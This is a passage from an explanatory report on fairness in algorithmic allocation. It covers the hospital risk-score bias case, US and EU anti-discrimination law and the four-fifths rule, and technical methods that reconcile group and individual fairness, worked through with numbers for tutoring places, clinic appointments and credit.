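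They then simulated a fairer list by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, a large change for a group that made up an eighth of the patients. The original disparity came from the choice of what to predict, not from a shortage of data on the smaller group.

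When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7 percent under one that predicted active chronic conditions. Neither model used race, so the remedy did not require extra points for Black patients. Predicting illness instead of cost changed which patients counted as similar, and this better individual comparison reduced a group disparity. Binns describes this kind of agreement between group and individual fairness. Friedler and colleagues' warning still applies, because recorded diagnoses are measurements too, and people with poor access to care may have illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

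The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer tested a score that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, asking it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

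In 2021, Obermeyer and a group at the University of Chicago published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations that use such tools to list their algorithms and write down what each ought to predict and what it actually predicts. At the hospital, the answers would have been illness and cost.

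## What do the law and current practice ask for?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, allows two kinds of discrimination claim, and one concerns how an employer treated a particular person. American law therefore only partly fits Almasi and Anahideh's argument that regulators mostly judge allocations by group, which they give as one reason for designing MetaCUB to protect groups.

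### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion. Title VII protects "any individual" against it. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that people in a majority group don't have to meet a higher burden of proof than anyone else.

This protection is much narrower than similarity-based individual fairness. Suppose Dana and Eli apply for a job with nearly identical qualifications, and the employer picks Eli because he supports the same football team. Dana has no claim under Title VII unless football was a pretext for discrimination based on her sex or another protected characteristic. American employers can generally treat similar people differently for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid.

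Disparate impact concerns the results of a practice that looks neutral. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test. Neither had a significant connection with job performance, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could be illegal even if the company had no intention to discriminate, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, sets out the steps of a case:

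1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A gap between groups can therefore be grounds for a case but is not enough to win it. Suppose the 100 places in the district's advanced mathematics class were jobs. The single cutoff on test marks gave group B an impact ratio of 0.38, so the district would have to show that the marks predict performance. If it showed this, group B's applicants would need to propose a better selection method. The gradual lottery would not qualify, because even its steepest version admitted weaker applicants on average. A test that measured ability just as well but was less affected by coaching might qualify.

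Algorithms do not always fit these categories. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises a paper that distinguishes three causes of biased results. A discriminatory rule written into the code counts as disparate treatment. A pattern learned from skewed data, as when a pooled rule fits only the larger group, belongs under disparate impact. An untested design choice, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost as a proxy for illness, falls under a duty to investigate that the law has barely developed.

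### The four-fifths rule with 100 applicants

The best-known test of whether a gap is large enough to matter comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

The table applies the rule to the 100 tutoring places as if they were jobs. The last column gives the chance that a lottery among all 1,000 applicants would produce a result at least that far from 90/10 in the same direction.

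| Places, A / B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance in a fair lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.47 | Fails, against B | 5% |
| 92 / 8 | 0.78 | Fails, against B | 31% |
| 91 / 9 | 0.89 | Passes | 44% |
| 88 / 12 | 0.81 | Passes | 29% |
| 87 / 13 | 0.74 | Fails, against A | 19% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.33 | Fails, against A | under 0.001% |

A split passes only if B gets between 9 and 12 places. A fair lottery gives a split outside that range about half the time, and moving one place from B to A can turn a pass into a fail. With ten times as many applicants and places, a fair lottery would fail the rule to B's disadvantage only about 2 percent of the time.

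Large groups have the opposite problem. If 900 of 10,000 B applicants and 9,100 of 90,000 A applicants get places, the impact ratio is again 0.89, which passes. But a fair lottery would give B 900 or fewer places less than once in 1,000 draws. Under the Guidelines, a large difference based on small numbers may not count if it isn't statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is.

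Significance tests can miss real bias against a small group because it can look like chance. If B got eight places this year, nobody could tell whether the cause was bias or chance. If B got eight places every year for ten years, a fair lottery would produce a total that low less than 2 percent of the time. An auditor can therefore detect bias much more easily by combining several years.

The 75/25 split fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, although it gives needy students in both groups the same chance. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that majority groups can bring disparate-impact claims too, so A's applicants could use this ratio to start a case. The district could answer that it selected for need. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, note that the four-fifths rule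 is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture disparate-impact law. Group statistics can also help to prove disparate treatment, according to the employment law firm Ogletree.

### When the two doctrines collide

In 2003, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. There were eight vacancies, and all ten candidates who ranked high enough for immediate promotion were white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

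The plaintiffs won *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) by five votes to four. The Supreme Court held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The low ratios did not meet this standard, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence that it had turned down an equally good alternative. The plaintiffs were in much the same position as the man in Binns's example, who lost his interview when an employer adjusted its model.

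The majority accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A planner who improves a model's data and features in advance is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who reruns the allocation after seeing the results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, replacing cost with illness in the hospital algorithm would be open to challenge if the aim were to admit more Black patients, but not if it were to find the sickest patients.

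*Ricci* left open whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court would have to face that question eventually.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025, the White House's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the effect has varied from one field to another.

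**Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. One commissioner objected that AI hiring tools can contain biases of their own. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional and proposed three limits:

- A practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
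- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- Any alternative must work equally well and cost no more.

The opinion draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. On this reading, a gap between groups is evidence that someone may have treated individuals unfairly, but it is no longer a wrong in itself. In the mathematics example, the district would now have to show that marks predict performance only if B's applicants could first cast doubt on the test.

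Former officials have replied that the opinion relies heavily on Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two doctrines, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still sue under the 1991 statute. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their results even if the Guidelines are rescinded. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

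**Lending.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version drops the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The new version also bars lenders from using race, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. The effective date is July 21, 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

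**Housing.** In January, the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules. Courts would then have to judge disparate-impact claims without the department's test, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. People could still bring these claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

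**Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which would cover the tutoring district, forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people cannot use it to sue over unintentional effects, so only agency rules covered those effects. The Justice Department rescinded its rule in December 2025, and the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will no longer treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If the district's flawed model gave B five places,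 federal officials would now need evidence that someone meant to harm B to treat that as discrimination.

The government is also collecting less of the information that group measures require. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex. In May, the CFPB dropped denial reasons, prices and detailed racial categories from its data on small-business loans.

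### State and city rules

States can keep their own standards. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 they would keep enforcing federal and state protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 makes employers liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. The executive order told the U.S. attorney general to look for ways to challenge such state laws.

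Under New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, employers must publish an independent audit with the impact ratio for each sex and racial group. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids publishing ratios that mean very little, but a group of 15 among 1,000 applicants may not appear in the audit.

Almasi and Anahideh's premise still describes disparate-impact law and much state regulation, but not disparate-treatment law. It was already at odds with federal policy when their paper appeared. Their system, MetaCUB, also divides a budget among racial groups, and the Office of Legal Counsel regards racial quotas as unconstitutional in themselves. The office still accepts group statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. On that view, a college that measures how much aid each group receives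 could still break the law by setting a share for each.

### Europe

European Union law has a similar pair of doctrines. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of race or ethnic origin, than another person "in a comparable situation". The other person can be hypothetical, so a claimant doesn't have to find a real one. Courts decide case by case who is comparable, and a similarity metric would have to express that judgment as a number.

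Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. This defence is harder to establish than the Office of Legal Counsel's version of business necessity. No four-fifths threshold applies, and a claimant can succeed without statistics if the nature of the rule makes the disadvantage clear.

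Matos and colleagues consider conditional parity to be the group measure that best fits EU law. In the tutoring district, that could mean comparing selection rates among A and B students with the same predicted need. But the result depends on the prediction. For example, the hospital algorithm would have passed a comparison of patients with the same predicted cost.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, covers many systems that allocate school places, jobs, credit and public benefits. Providers of these systems must check their training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and the data must adequately represent the people on whom the system will be used. The act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. It allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias,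 since they cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but it does not guarantee that similar applicants get the same decision.

### What practitioners measure

Health care researchers measure fairness almost exclusively between groups. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. All 35 used group measures, and none used an individual one. Sixteen compared some form of accuracy across groups, eight compared calibration, and nine or 11 compared selection rates (the review gives both figures).

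The review's search method explains part of this. The researchers searched, up to November 2022, for work on racial and ethnic bias, which almost by definition compares groups. But Matos and colleagues searched more broadly, for fairness metrics in clinical prediction models between 2014 and 2024, and got nearly the same result. Of the 63 metrics they found, 61 were for groups and two for individuals.

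Gadhoumi and colleagues suggest that group measures are better established, easier to interpret and a closer fit with regulation, whereas individual and counterfactual measures require researchers to model things about a patient that nobody can observe. This explains well why counterfactual measures are absent, since they depend on what would have happened to the same patient if they had been of another race. Similarity-based fairness doesn't require this, but it does require a metric for how similar two patients are, so a hospital would have to decide how similar a patient with diabetes is to a patient with heart failure.

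The popularity of group measures does not show that they work well. Thirty of the 35 studies reported success, but they had no common standard for a meaningful reduction in bias, and none tested its method in real clinical practice. The review also lists Obermeyer and colleagues' study as one of two with no observable effect, although a revised score in that study removed most of the bias.

Gadhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that group measures can miss unfairness within a group. Matos and colleagues found that the metrics in use also don't adequately quantify uncertainty. If a hospital publishes an impact ratio for a group of 100 patients without a margin of error, it could report a bias that is due only to chance or miss a real one.

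## How can an allocation respect both, and at what cost?

Practitioners rarely combine group and individual measures, but researchers have designed several methods that do. Nine of the 15 works in the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues add penalties to a model's training. The model then minimises

prediction errors + w₁ × (gap between groups) + w₂ × (inconsistency between similar people)

and the designer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Penalties discourage violations without ruling any out, so the finished model may break both standards. They can also neglect a small group if they average inconsistency over all pairs of people.

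Other designs come with guarantees. Most of them preserve similar treatment within each group but relax it somewhat across groups.

### Matching one group to the other

Dwork and colleagues call their version "fair affirmative action". It requires equal selection rates and enforces the similarity condition within each group. Take the district's advanced mathematics class, where B's marks are spread like A's but average 5 marks lower. The method has three steps:

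1. Match each B student to one or more A students, so that the matches cover A evenly and the average distance between matched students is as small as possible. Similar B students must have largely overlapping matches.
2. Choose the best rule for A alone, subject to the similarity condition. The benefit of giving an A student a place includes the benefit to the B students matched to that student.
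3. Give each B student the average chance of the A students matched to them.

One of the matches with the smallest average distance pairs each B student with A students who scored 5 marks more. This match skips the overlap requirement, but the final chances still satisfy the condition inside B because every B student moves by the same 5 marks. If a student's chance may rise by 2 percentage points per mark, the lottery starts at 48.1 marks for A and 43.1 for B, and it selects 10 percent of each group.

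A student with 60 marks now has a 24 percent chance in A and a 34 percent chance in B. That 10-percentage-point difference equals the largest group gap that the earth mover's bound allows for a shared lottery with the same slope. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version. They take each B member's worst violation of the similarity condition with anyone in A, and show that the average of these violations over B is at most the average distance of the match.

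The average mark of the class falls only slightly, from 61.1 under the shared lottery to 61.0, because only about four places go to different students. The loss is also small when students are ranked within their own group.

A district could also get equal rates by dropping the similarity condition between groups, but it could then fill B's places with B's weakest students. Dwork and colleagues point out that the match protects against this because it keeps B students close to comparable A students. They also allow a version in which the decision maker has no say over B and step 2 counts only the benefit to A. This version might suit a lender that knows little about B or has a history of discriminating against it.

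The match doesn't help when a feature means different things in the two groups. In the summer course example, it pairs B students who have x with A students who have x at distance zero, although x predicts benefit only in A. With 900 students in A and 100 in B, each A student counts a ninth as much as a B student in step 2. The rule therefore suits A, and none of B's places go to students who would benefit.

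### Moving the scores part of the way

Xu and Strohmer study the smallest correction that equalizes two groups' scores. It gives the same score to people at the same percentile of their own group. Suppose a college admits equal numbers of men and women, and predicts a grade average of 3.4 for the median woman and 3.2 for the median man. The full correction gives both 3.3, and a half correction gives her 3.35 and him 3.25.

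The correction breaks the strict slope condition, and adding random noise doesn't fix this. Xu and Strohmer show that if the noise averages zero, a man and a woman with the same original prediction still have different expected results.

The looser condition, under which people within ε of each other must get results within δ, can survive the correction. Xu and Strohmer prove that it does if no score moves by more than

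(δ − ε) / 2

because two people who start at most ε apart can then drift apart by at most δ − ε. If the full correction moves some scores further than this, a partial one still qualifies. A correction that goes a fraction t of the way is safe when t times the largest full move is within the limit.

This test is stricter than it needs to be when one group is much larger. In the tutoring district, the full correction closes a gap of 0.5 points by raising A's need scores by 0.05 and lowering B's by 0.45. Suppose δ − ε is 0.3. Because the largest move is 0.45, the test allows only a third of the correction, which leaves a gap of 0.33. But the full correction puts two people with the same score, one from each group, only 0.5 points apart, so 60 percent of it would be safe and would leave a gap of 0.2. With groups of equal size, every score moves by 0.25 and the test allows the full 60 percent.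 A designer who relied on the test alone would conclude that unequal group sizes make the two standards harder to reconcile, when in this case they make no difference.

### Odds that rise with the score

Equalized odds requires the same error rates in both groups, and a separate cutoff for each group usually can't achieve this. Hardt and colleagues' solution gives each group two cutoffs. It refuses people below the lower one, accepts people above the upper one, and gives everyone in between the same chance of acceptance.

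*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects applicants in a data set of US credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the lower scorer is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with 25. Black applicants between their own two cutoffs have a 97.2 percent chance, which no white applicant can have. Small and colleagues consider this a separate unfairness and want any chance available to one group to be available to the others.

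Their method replaces the fixed chance with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower cutoff to 100 percent at the upper one. If the fixed chance was p, the curve reaches p after a fraction 1 − p of the distance between the cutoffs, which keeps its average height at p. With cutoffs at 40 and 60 and a fixed chance of 50 percent, the simplest curve rises by 5 percentage points per mark. With a fixed chance of 80 percent, it rises by 20 points per mark up to a mark of 44 and by 1.25 points per mark after that. The slope is always finite but can be steep.

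On the credit data, the new curves kept the groups' error rates almost exactly equal and left accuracy at about 82 percent. The steepest rise per score point depended on the group:

| Curve | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance between cutoffs | a jump | a jump | a jump |
| Straight lines | 4.4 points | 14.8 points | 22.2 points |
| Smoothest curve | 2.7 points | 6.4 points | 9.2 points |

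Black applicants have weaker protection than white applicants on either curve, since a small difference in score can change their chances by more. Hispanic applicants have no protection, because the method gives them a single cutoff at 30, where their chance still jumps from 0 to 100 percent. They get a single cutoff because their scores predicted repayment least well at the chosen error rates. On the smoothest curve, a higher score can lower a person's chance unless p is between 40 and 60 percent.

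Small and colleagues assume that people in different groups never count as similar. This removes the conflict between groups by definition, but a white applicant who compares himself to a Black applicant with the same score would not accept the assumption.

### Lotteries with fixed group totals

Even when every tutoring applicant has the same 10 percent chance, the draw can select the groups at unequal rates. The district can avoid this by drawing 90 names from A and 10 from B. Every student still has a 10 percent chance, and the groups' selection rates always match.

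Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar, in *Individual Fairness under Group Fairness Constraints in Bipartite Matching*, extend this idea to people who have preferences, such as pupils applying to several schools. Each school sets a minimum and maximum number of pupils from each group. Each pupil's chance of getting one of their top choices must fall within a guaranteed range, for example at least 60 percent for their top two. The algorithm finds a set of allocations that all respect the schools' limits, assigns them probabilities that meet the pupils' guarantees, and draws one according to those probabilities.

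The individual guarantee holds only before the draw, and it sets a range for each pupil's chances without comparing similar pupils. A designer could address this by giving similar pupils similar ranges. When each pupil belongs to exactly one group, the algorithm efficiently finds an exact solution or reports that none exists. When groups overlap, as when pupils are grouped by both race and sex, even deciding whether an allocation can meet all the minimum numbers is computationally intractable in general. Panda and colleagues' algorithms for overlapping groups therefore use only maximum numbers and satisfy the pupils' guarantees approximately.

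### Goods and tasks

Economists often judge an allocation by envy. It is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share. This is often impossible with goods that can't be split, such as places on a course, so the usual standard allows envy that would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share.

*For One and All* (Scarlett, Teh and Zick, 2023) applies this standard to both individuals and groups, comparing groups by the average value their members receive. Suppose there are five identical goods, one person in the first group and two in the second. If the single person gets one good and the other two get two each, no individual envies another by more than one good. But the group standard fails, because the first group averages 1 and the second would still average 1.5 after losing a good. Giving the single person two goods, and the others two and one, meets both standards.

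Their main procedure takes turns. The group with the fewest goods per member goes next, and within it the member with the fewest goods picks a favourite from what is left. The guarantee depends on how people value the goods:

- If everyone values the goods identically, a variant of the procedure satisfies the group standard and a stronger individual one, under which removing any single good from the envied share ends the envy.
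- If people agree within groups but not between them, the procedure satisfies both standards.
- If everyone has different values, the individual standard still holds, but the group standard holds only to within a factor of three. A group's view of another group's goods is then the average value its own members would get from them.

The stronger version can fail for groups. Suppose two pairs of people divide one very valuable good and three minor ones. Under individual fairness, each person gets one good, so one pair gets the valuable good and a minor one. The other pair would envy the first even if the first pair lost its minor good.

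Any choice of students for the tutoring places meets the individual standard, because each student gets at most one place and removing it always ends the envy. But if the places are identical, only the 90/10 split meets the group standard. With 91 places for A and 9 for B, A's rate is still 10 percent after losing a place, against B's 9 percent. With 89 and 11, B's rate is still 10 percent after losing a place, against A's 9.9 percent. Removing one place lowers the rate of a group of 900 by only 0.11 percentage points, so a small group has a complaint almost as soon as it falls behind a large one.

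Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by Design in Task Allocation*, use a different group standard. They study reverse auctions, in which workers bid for tasks and the lowest price normally wins, which can shut out communities with higher costs. Their mechanism, GIFTA, works as follows:

1. It splits the workers at random into a learning half and an allocation half.
2. From the learning half's bids, it estimates the cost and the benefit to workers of giving each task to each group.
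3. It sets each group's chance of getting each task, so that the total cost is as low as possible and the groups' total expected benefits differ by no more than a tolerance ε.
4. For each task, it draws a group, then draws a worker from that group's allocation half, with chances inversely proportional to their bids.

A worker who bids $10 is twice as likely to win as one in the same group who bids $20. Workers whose bids differ by a small percentage therefore have similar chances of winning, but this is guaranteed only within a group. The payments are set so that workers do best, on average, by bidding their true costs.

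GIFTA compares the groups' total benefits, whereas Scarlett and colleagues compare averages. Equal total benefits would favour the members of the smaller group, just as equal totals of tutoring places would.

In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, GIFTA produced much smaller gaps between groups than an ordinary second-price auction, with a modest rise in total cost. Tighter fairness tolerances raised the cost further. Workers in the same group had nearly equal chances of winning under GIFTA, whereas the difference reached its maximum of 1 in the ordinary auction. Part of this result is automatic, because every worker's chance is small in a large group, so the differences are small too. GIFTA's guarantee of fairness between groups is approximate and improves as the number of workers grows.

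### Scarce places and uneven information

Group standards can greatly reduce the benefit of an allocation when a decision maker knows much more about one group than another. Suppose a clinic has 20 specialist appointments and two groups of 500 patients, with 25 patients in each group who have a serious condition. From its records, the clinic can identify every ill patient in the first group but can't distinguish between patients in the second, where each has a 5 percent chance of being ill.

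Without a fairness rule, the first group gets all 20 appointments and the clinic sees 20 ill patients. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to see the same share of the ill in each group. An appointment in the second group is a twentieth as likely to go to someone ill, so it needs 20 times as many appointments. The second group therefore gets about 19 of the 20, and the clinic sees about two ill patients in total.

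Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a general version. Under equal opportunity, the group with weaker records gets at least as high a selection rate as the other group when these conditions hold:

- The predictions are accurate on average in both groups.
- Above some level of risk, the better-known group always has a larger share of members with predictions that high.
- Both groups have the same base rate, or the group with weaker records has the higher one.
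- Places are scarce enough that the cutoffs fall in this upper range and every extra place would still reach some people in need.

The tilt becomes extreme when the people selected from the less-known group have a predicted risk close to zero, as in the clinic. The conditions don't require that group to be small, though small groups often have weaker records.

Their milder alternative, proportional fairness, chooses the allocation that maximises

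Σ (group's share of the population) × log(successful places per member)

where a successful place is one that goes to a person in need. The logarithm makes the first few successes in a group very valuable, so no group with anything to gain ends up with nothing. Weighting by population share means that splitting a group in two at random doesn't change the answer. In the clinic, each group gets 10 appointments, and the clinic sees 10 or 11 ill patients.

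Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, with two equal groups, proportional fairness always achieves at least half as many successes as the best unrestricted allocation. With unequal groups, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the dominant, well-known group. The guarantee is therefore strong if that group has 90 percent of the people but weak if it has 10 percent.

They also propose "achievable" equal opportunity, which counts, for each group, only the people in need whom the decision maker could have reached by giving every place to that group. With two groups of any size, it keeps at least half of the successes.

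The table applies these rules to the tutoring places. As in the earlier example, the district knows exactly which students in A need help. Half the students in B need help, but the district has no way to tell which.

| Rule | Places, A / B | Needy students served, A / B | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve as many as possible | 100 / 0 | 67% / 0% | 100 |
| Proportional fairness | 90 / 10 | 60% / 10% | 95 |
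| Equal opportunity | 60 / 40 | 40% / 40% | 80 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 / 50 | 33% / 50% | 75 |

The achievable version of equal opportunity is meant to be less strict than the ordinary one, but here it gives up more. If all 100 places went to one group, the district could reach all 50 needy students in B but only 100 of the 150 in A. The rule therefore leaves 50 needy students in A out of its calculation and moves places to B.

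The loss comes from the district's poor records. If it could identify need in B as well as in A, equal opportunity would split the places 75/25 and all 100 would go to needy students. Better records on 100 students would let the district help 20 more needy students across the two groups without changing the fairness rule.

### Levelling down

The clinic's loss is an extreme example of levelling down, making a better-off group worse off without benefiting the other. This is a common complaint about group fairness, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods achieve equality this way.

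In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can flag more of the borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, flagging more would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

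By default, standard tools equalize groups by lowering one group's rate while raising the other's, because they look for the most accurate model that meets the equality condition. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have uncertain cases, so the tools change predictions in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. When they used Fairlearn to equalize selection rates or the detection of positive cases on the Adult income data, women's rates rose and men's fell. The IBM tool had the same effect on German credit data. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Users may not notice because reports usually give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

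The levelling-down objection applies only when one group's loss isn't needed for the other's gain, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. A district with 100 places and more than 100 applicants can't raise B's rate without lowering A's, so moving a place from A to B is redistribution. Levelling down would mean leaving places empty. But redistribution can come close to levelling down. In the clinic, meeting equal opportunity takes 19 appointments from patients known to be ill and benefits about one ill patient in the other group.

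Another reply is that the decision maker should bear the burden of poor predictions. Hardt and colleagues make this argument, and Small and colleagues also use it to defend their curves. The curves hold every group to the error rates of the group for which the model predicts worst, and only the model's owner can invest in better data. But the burden also falls on applicants or patients until the owner acts, and an owner who can shift it to them has less reason to act quickly.

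Some egalitarians would say that equality has value in itself, or that a visible loss to the advantaged group may create pressure for social change. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such arguments and conclude that they rarely justify levelling down in practice, because developers seldom measure the harms and benefits needed to support them.

One proposal is to set minimum rates instead. Every group must reach a set standard, such as detecting at least 85 percent of cancers, and groups already above it don't have to come down. In the district with poor records on B, a floor of 20 percent of needy students would require 20 places for B. The other 80 would go to needy students in A, so the district would serve 90 needy students in total, compared with 80 under equal opportunity. B's 20 places would still come from A, and someone has to decide how high the floor should be.

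### The tutoring places under two designs

Now suppose the district has usable records on both groups and its model sorts students into three bands. Students in the top band have a 75 percent chance of needing tutoring, those in the middle band have a 25 percent chance, and those in the bottom band have none. These probabilities are equally accurate for both groups.

| | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band | Students who need tutoring |
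|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 500 | 150 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Under the similarity condition, two students' chances of a place may differ by no more than the difference in their predicted need. A top-band student's chance can therefore be at most 50 points higher than a middle-band student's.

The best shared rule gives top-band students a 54 percent chance of selection and middle-band students 4 percent. Dwork and colleagues' matching design instead gives A and B equal selection rates. It matches each top-band B student to a mixture of A students, about a fifth from the top band, half from the middle and a third from the bottom. The other design, which follows Small and colleagues, gives each group its own gradual rule, and the district tunes the two rules until needy students have the same chance in both groups.

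| | Shared rule | Matching, equal rates | Separate gradual rules, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, A / B | 67 / 33 | 90 / 10 | 79 / 21 |
| Selection rates, A / B | 7.4% / 33.3% | 10% / 10% | 8.7% / 21.4% |
| Needy students served, A / B | 29% / 49% | 35% / 15% | 32% / 32% |
| Chance for a top-band student, A / B | 54% / 54% | 60% / 16% | 57% / 36% |
| Students who pass the exam | 868 | 860 | 864 |

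All three rules satisfy the similarity condition within each group, but only the shared rule satisfies it between groups. Matching creates a 44-point difference between top-band students in A and B, and equal opportunity creates a 21-point difference. Both also help fewer students overall than the shared rule.

Both designs take places away from B, the smaller and needier group. Equal selection rates do not account for B's greater need. Equal opportunity does, but need is harder to spot in A, where 75 of the 150 needy students are in the top band, compared with 45 of 50 in B. A therefore requires more places to reach the same share of its needy students. Bachmat and Livni Navon describe this effect, which here favours the majority.

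The shared rule also doesn't get the most students to pass. If the district dropped similar treatment between groups and set no group target, it would give each group 50 places, and 872 or 873 students would pass. Raising the chances of A's top band above 50 percent would also give places to some of A's 300 middle-band students, few of whom need them. B has only 20 middle-band students, so its top band can have a 75 percent chance with few places going to the middle band. A top-band student in A would then have a 50 percent chance, 25 points lower than a student in B with the same predicted need. In the United States, a public school district that set separate odds by race would probably have to defend them in court.
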